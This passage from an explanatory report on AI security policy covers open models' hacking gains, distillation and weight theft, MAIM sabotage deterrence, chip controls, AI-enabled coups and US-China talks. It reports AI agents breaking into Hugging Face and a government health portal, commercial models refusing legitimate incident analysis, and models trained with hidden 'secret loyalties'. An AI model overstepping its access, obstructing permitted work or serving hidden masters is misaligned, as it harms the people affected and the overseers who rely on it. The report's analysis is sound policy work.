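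|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open, June) | 11 | None reported | Not given here |
| Kimi K3 (open, July) | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts | 0 |
| Mythos Preview (closed, first version, April) | 22 | 3 in 10 attempts | Not given here |
| Best American models in July (closed) | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts | 20 on average |

Kimi K3's single takeover shows that an open model can occasionally do what no model had done before April. The takeovers alone don't show that Kimi K3 was worse than Mythos Preview, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. The average number of steps suggests it was worse, and the exploit test shows a large gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models of July.

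Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked it as the best open model for hacking and put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Counting from its August release, that makes it about as good as the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Epoch had listed no newer comparison by 26 November, so the published tests do not show that any open model had fully caught up by then, though a newer one may have.

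GLM-5.3 has nevertheless made part of the restricted ability available to everyone. Software makers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. Epoch's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Working from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but an attacker needs only one flaw for which users have not yet installed the fix.

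AISI warns that the lag it measured may not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because both were unusually large advances. A four-month lag normally means that open models are four months of ordinary progress behind. If Mythos Preview represented a year of ordinary progress, open models would need more than four months to match it unless they made a similar jump.

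### What defenders can do in the interval

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos, so defenders appear to be using the time. The Firefox result suggests software makers should also shorten the delay between publishing a fix and sending out the update. Operators who can't quickly update old equipment can disconnect it from the internet and practise running it by hand, as the water authority's staff did in Aliquippa.

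A formula from Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives the chance that a defender finishes in time:

chance = *μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *μ* is 1 divided by the average number of years a defender needs to put protection in place. *λ* is the same for an adversary getting a comparable model by some other route, and *τ* is the number of years until anyone can download one. Commey's illustrative values give the defender about five months on average and the adversary about 13. The defender then has a 50% chance of finishing first if *τ* is four months and a 63% chance if it is seven. A defender who needs two years on average, as many utilities might, has a 13% to 20% chance.

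Z.ai allowed much less time when it released GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai spent the time testing the model with vetted security partners. Under the same assumptions, even the faster defender would have only a 9% chance of finishing in two weeks.

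### The hardware and skill that remain

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people have the hardware to run it. Its 2.8 trillion numbers would fill about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Moonshot recommends at least 64 *accelerators*, the specialised chips that run AI. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion numbers, is much easier to run but would still need a powerful server.

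Renting access is cheap. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the company that hosts the model may keep records of a renter's requests. A group that wants complete privacy has to buy the hardware and find someone who can keep it running. It must also choose a target, get a first foothold and recognise when the model is wrong.

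A state or a large armed group could manage this, but an individual would probably need a smaller model. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed frontier models by a year or less in general performance. If the same lag holds for hacking, an individual could run something like Mythos Preview at home by about April 2027.

### Copying by distillation

Companies often use distillation on their own models, training a cheaper version to imitate the original's answers. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for large, covert campaigns to copy another company's model without permission. In its September report, it accuses seven companies based in China of this and gives figures for five of them. An exchange is one request and its answer.

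| Company and its models | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two are SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought recorded conversations with Claude and that MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba moved to another.

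Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, but it competes with all seven companies and outsiders cannot check its records. The totals do not measure how much each company copied. Z.ai used many of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for help with its own AI research.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. One of these customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing video surveillance of a single person. This customer got Claude's help without asking for it, although Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

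Distillation can copy abilities visible in a model's answers, such as reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic's experiments suggest that better reasoning carries over to other subjects, so a copy may become better at dangerous biology or hacking even if the copied answers hardly mention them. The copy lacks the original's safeguards. The copier does not get the original's weights, so it needs its own model and the computing power to train it.

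Someone trying to copy a model learns little from requests it refuses. According to Anthropic, Z.ai wanted to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3 but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards its staff thought were weaker. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted users can use.

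A terrorist cell could not run such a campaign, but it can download the copied model if the company that made it publishes the weights. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 soon after the campaign Anthropic describes, though Anthropic does not say how much the model gained from it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The researchers did not prove this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

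If copying explains much of the short lag, blocking it would give defenders more time. Anthropic now shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which makes stolen answers less useful for training. It also requires identity checks when an account looks suspicious. These measures help less if copiers can switch to a company with weaker protections.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that its safeguards hide. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) describes five levels of security, each defined by the attackers a company should be able to stop.

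| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority |

Each level builds on the ones below it. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could reach level 5 without several years of work and help from governments, and no leading company is known to claim that it has. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That is roughly level 3, except that it leaves out the insiders who are hardest to stop. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended levels 2 to 4 for different dangerous abilities, but this is a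 goal and doesn't show that the company's security meets those levels. OpenAI describes its measures without using RAND's scale.

A model's size offers some protection against theft. If a company let only 100 gigabytes a day leave the computers that hold a 2.8-terabyte model, a thief would need 28 days to copy it over the network, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic introduced a limit of this kind in 2025.

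Insiders are harder to stop because some employees need the weights to run and improve the model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers, which he had uploaded to a personal account over many months. Customers' employees can be a risk too. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked the weights of one of Mistral's older models.

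*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority. They also gave high rankings to hardware that protects a model's weights while it runs and to tamper-resistant modules for storing them. Such hardware could let an engineer use a model without being able to copy it, which would help against insiders as well as hackers. The paper also calls for staff vetting suited to sensitive AI work. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and could profit from some of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

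The second *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no company or government appears to have confirmed a theft from a leading developer since then. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer might not notice that a file had been copied, and a spy agency that stole one would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Should developers publish their most capable models?

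The case for restriction is strongest when attackers have no other way to get a capable model. A state may copy or steal one, but a small gang usually can't. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI doubts that openness helps attackers and defenders equally. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

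Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, replies that restricting models without offering a supervised alternative may send people to suppliers with less oversight. Companies and governments in many countries lack the computing power to train a large model. If they cannot download a Western one, they may use a foreign service or a model from a less careful developer, and Western regulators will see less of what they do. In a survey Gomes cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that their employees used banned AI tools. That shows people get around office rules, but it is weak evidence about weapons. A better example is the biology platform in Anthropic's September report, whose developer used more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse.

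As long as open models trail closed ones, switching to an open model still means accepting weaker help. Gomes also points out that customers can weaken the safeguards of some closed models if the company lets them retrain the models. That is a good reason to supervise retraining, but the company can still close a customer's account. Gomes's proposal relies on controls built into chips and an international body somewhat like the IAEA.

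Some safety research also requires the weights, because researchers need to examine a model's internal workings or test how easily someone could alter it. AISI uses open models for part of its work. A developer could give closed weights to selected researchers instead, but each extra holder increases the risk of a leak like Mistral's.

Open models can help defenders in an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. According to Commey, the staff then used GLM-5.2 on their own computers to examine more than 17,000 events, which also kept sensitive data inside the company. The incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct legitimate work, but weaker evidence for publishing weights to everyone, because a developer could give vetted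 responders a private copy in advance.

Commey makes the disagreement more precise by modelling whom restriction delays. With his illustrative values, a sophisticated adversary has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, and an ordinary defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the AI model gives both certain access, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversary and 50 for the defender. An opportunistic attacker with no substitute gains nearly 100 points. Restriction therefore delays opportunists most, then ordinary defenders, then sophisticated adversaries.

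Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start before publication in 31%, keeping permanent control in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions instead of estimating them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. With wider ranges, publishing with safeguards was best in 33% of combinations and permanent control in 32%. Permanent control was best in 38% of combinations where opportunistic misuse was most harmful, but in only 2.5% where it was least harmful.

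The case for open models is stronger for software than for pathogens. Thousands of programmers can use an open model to find flaws, and one repair can protect every user. Few people could turn a model's advice on dangerous viruses into a vaccine. Even a good vaccine takes time to make and distribute, while a single successful misuse could kill many people.

A developer may be able to publish a useful model that lacks the most dangerous knowledge of biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of small models, which then withstood a much larger amount of hostile retraining than models with ordinary safeguards. The models could still use dangerous information included in a question, so this method hinders a beginner more than an expert who already has the right papers.

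## Weapons not yet invented: the Superintelligence Strategy proposal

In the earlier cases, AI helped people with familiar kinds of weapons and attacks. A general superhuman AI might invent new kinds. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes how rival states could deter one another from using such an AI to dominate the world, and how they could keep it away from terrorists.

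### Would faster thinking produce new weapons?

The argument for new weapons has four premises:

1. AI will do research far faster and better than people can.
2. Faster research will produce working weapons in years instead of decades.
3. Some of those weapons will be cheap enough for small groups.
4. Defences will not improve at the same rate.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI research to speed up because AI will improve AI. If a company had one AI system that matched the best human researchers and worked a hundred times as fast, it could run 10,000 copies. Even a tenfold speed-up overall would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. Claude already does some of Anthropic's research under supervision. But the 10,000 copies would need computing power to test their ideas, and they would have to share the same chips.

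How much faster research would speed up weapons depends on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking takes up a share *s* of a project's time, and AI does that part *k* times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *k*)

| Share of time spent thinking | AI thinks 10 times as fast | AI thinks 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
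| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times |

Even an extremely fast AI could fit 30 years of work into three only if more than 90% of those 30 years would have gone to thinking. Thinking has probably taken a much smaller share of large weapons projects. The Manhattan Project spent over 80% of its money on plants to make uranium and plutonium, and about 4% on the laboratory that designed the bombs. The designers had settled on a design for the uranium bomb by early 1945 but had to wait until July for enough uranium.

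AI might also shorten the slow part by replacing experiments with simulations. AlphaFold did this for protein shapes, but its developers trained it on more than 100,000 structures that other scientists had worked out in laboratories over decades. Much less data would exist for a new kind of weapon. The second premise is therefore most convincing for cyberweapons, which are software and can be tested thousands of times a day, and least convincing for anything that needs a new kind of factory.

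A new weapon would not necessarily be cheap. But in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with household materials. Scientists could not have known that this was impossible until they had done the research. A century of weapons research has found no cheap way for a small group to destroy a city, except possibly engineered pathogens. That is only somewhat reassuring, because state laboratories had little reason to look for weapons that anyone could copy.

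Defenders would also have AI and could use it to search for new weapons and prepare for them. The search is risky because it produces a list of weapons that someone could steal. Defenders also have to build and distribute the protection, which is again the slow part of the formula. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for biology and old equipment, but doubtful for software that updates quickly.

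### What the weapons might be

All the candidates are conjecture. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions cyberweapons that could cripple a whole country's infrastructure, advanced drones, and ways to find the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* sorts eight technologies by how soon AI might make them more dangerous. Bioweapons and cyberattacks come first, then drones, automated military command and faster weapons research, and finally advanced nuclear arms, weapons in orbit and molecular-scale "nanoweapons". Martin relied on intuition to score the scenarios in which people might use them, so his ranking is only a reasonable guess at where to look first.

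In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala and colleagues asked scientists not to create bacteria built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, because such bacteria might spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. They thought nobody would be able to make them for at least a decade, but AI might shorten that time. An army would have little use for a weapon that would also kill its own side, but a group like Aum Shinrikyo might want one.

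A state that wanted to dominate others would have to prevent nuclear retaliation, which is very hard. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and a new defence has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping them all is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). An attacker could avoid this problem by exploiting a single flaw to disable the rival's whole command system, but could not safely test the attack beforehand. The rival could not rule out such a flaw, and might act out of fear long before anyone had a working weapon.

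### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors start from that fear. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage it, and that expecting this will deter each state from trying. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage. They could move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

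The name MAIM recalls *mutual assured destruction*, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, so a state that does nothing stays safe. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, perhaps on incomplete intelligence. This makes MAIM more like the campaigns against secret nuclear programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime programme, and American cyber operations against North Korea.

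Those campaigns are weak evidence that sabotage can stop a determined state. The cyberattack on Iran's enrichment plant broke about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. North Korea still built its bombs, and Germany had already given its programme a low priority. Neither Germany nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas under MAIM the United States and China, which both have them, would sabotage each other.

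An AI project may also be easier to repair than an enrichment plant. Engineers save copies of a model throughout training, so an attack that wipes one data centre might set them back only weeks. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expresses doubt that sabotage could stop a rival's progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could make covert sabotage less and less feasible. States would then have only the threat of missile attacks, which the paper argues would be dangerously unstable.

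It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show whether the chips inside are running an existing model for customers or training a new one. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists unclear red lines and limited visibility among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. It also mentions the difficulty of telling who carried out an attack. A state might blame the wrong country for a failed training run and attack it.

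According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the plan's measures to reduce these dangers include communication and verification between rivals, and data centres in rural areas, where an attack would not kill civilians. Verification would help most, but it requires rivals to show each other their most valuable technology, and a state that trusted its rival that much would have less need to threaten sabotage.

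Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks. The prediction that states will be tempted to sabotage each other is convincing, but it is much less clear that the temptation would keep the peace. If governments believe that losing the race means permanent defeat, the state that is behind has a strong reason to attack early, and the state that is ahead has a strong reason to hide its progress and finish quickly.

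### Chips as the new uranium

The threat of sabotage cannot deter terrorists, who have no large AI project to lose. To stop them, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments control advanced chips, companies protect model weights, and safeguards block dangerous uses. The paper compares chips to uranium. Governments would license chip sales, track the chips and stop smugglers.

Chips are the best thing to control because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. But small numbers of chips are easy to hide, and customers can rent access to them from another country. Running a trained model also takes far fewer chips than training it did. A thief can make any number of copies of a model, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

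Training also gets cheaper as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $5.5 million in five years, even if chip prices didn't fall. The paper's uncertainty range of five to 14 months puts that future cost between about $250,000 and $50 million. Chip controls can therefore keep an ability from small groups for some years, but probably not permanently.

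The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence is the H200, which the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, calls Nvidia's second tier. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it wants to make its own chips, and that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

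Yet leading Chinese models are only months behind American ones at hacking, even though China's chips are years behind, if Bessent is right. Smuggled or rented chips, skilled Chinese engineers and distillation may all help explain this. The controls may still have slowed China, since nobody knows how good its models would be without them. President Trump pointed out a drawback of the controls, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If America does not sell chips to China, he said, "they'll make them themselves".

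### A secret project or an open one?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI as capable as people in every field. The table compares a secret national project with an open one, which would make its existence and aims public and admit outside inspectors but would not publish its model weights.

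| | Secret national project | Open project with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Fewer people know the secrets, but outsiders cannot help spot a spy | Inspectors learn more, and each is a possible leak |
| Oversight | A few officials with clearances | Legislators, courts and outside scientists |
| Rivals' fears | Rivals may assume the worst | Rivals can check some claims |
| Speed | First call on money and chips, but divided teams | Wider advice, but slower approval |

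The original Manhattan Project is a warning on several of these points. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb in 1949 was close to a copy. Harry Truman learned what the project was for only after he became president in April 1945, although he had been vice-president for nearly three months. Many of the scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. Germany had decided by 1942 against a large-scale effort to build one, but because it kept its small programme secret, its enemies kept racing to build a bomb first.

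The secret Manhattan Project produced a bomb in about three years, and Germany and Japan never learned enough to interfere. A secret AI project would be harder to hide because large data centres use as much electricity as a city, and the companies that know how to train frontier models employ people from many countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes a national project of this kind because rivals would probably notice it and respond with sabotage.

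A public project with secret weights seems safer unless speed matters most. Inspectors could confirm a data centre's purpose without taking a copy of the model, though nobody has yet shown that rival governments would accept such inspections. Without them, announcing the project would do little to reassure a rival, because the announcement could be false.

### When only a few people have access

Keeping the best AI within a small group protects it from terrorists and spies but gives that group great power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a few officials or company leaders could use it to take over a country. People who seize power have always needed help from others. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but the coup collapsed when troops did not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI could do the work of soldiers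 and officials, they could no longer stop a coup by refusing to help.

The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. A company's leaders could train a *secret loyalty* into a model, so that it still serves them after the army or the government buys it. Or a few people could keep the strongest model to themselves and use it for hacking, planning and weapons design, as a company could with a model that only its staff use.

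A coup of this kind is still some way off. Armies consist mostly of people, and somebody has to build, fuel and repair their drones. Several companies are also close behind the leader, so no small group has the best AI to itself for long. That would change if AI research sped up as much as Hendrycks and his co-authors expect, because a lead of a few months could be worth years of progress. Hiding a secret loyalty in a model would probably require help from engineers, any of whom could report it. But tests might miss a loyalty that the model showed only in rare circumstances. Martin thinks a totalitarian regime is unlikely to use AI to control most of humanity, though this too is his intuition.

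Davidson and colleagues want models to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to check models for secret loyalties, and several independent groups to have access to the strongest models. The demand for refusals conflicts with the Pentagon's wish for Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of its models. A general might consider a model unreliable if it can refuse orders, while a parliament might value that ability. Ideally, the legislature would decide in advance which orders a military model should refuse, so that neither a company nor a commander could decide alone.

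Sharing access more widely also conflicts with keeping weapons knowledge secret. Martin observes that protecting against terrorists and against excessive surveillance can require seemingly contradictory measures. The conflict is limited, because a coup becomes harder once a few rival institutions, such as the legislature and the courts, have access to the same model, and none of them needs to publish it.

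Six American companies accepted some outside checks in a voluntary accord with the White House in September, and officials met them on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company should hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027. One stated purpose is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor might also discover that an executive was misusing a model, but the announced deadlines do not mention this.

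### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries that would matter most for MAIM, have begun to talk about AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that they had just held their first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had discussed AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in 2024. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, the two governments announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". This is Trump's preferred name for the technology, and it does not mean that the talks concern only superhuman AI.

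The channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He suggests that a likely example is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal.

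Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account is more cautious. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the whole operation, a difference that mattered a great deal in the approval of targets in Iran.

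The Shenzhen understanding covers more than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details. At the same summit, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

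None of the published commitments limits the development of superhuman AI, allows inspections of data centres or defines what would justify sabotage. A rule that a person must approve major operations would still let a leader order an attack on a rival's data centre or use an AI-designed weapon. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could eventually help them agree on which abilities are dangerous.

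The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese data centre by accident, Chinese officials could easily mistake the break-in for deliberate sabotage and retaliate. A quick, credible explanation through the channel might prevent that. But a government that had ordered the attack could also use the channel to call it an accident, so the explanation would need evidence that the other side could check.
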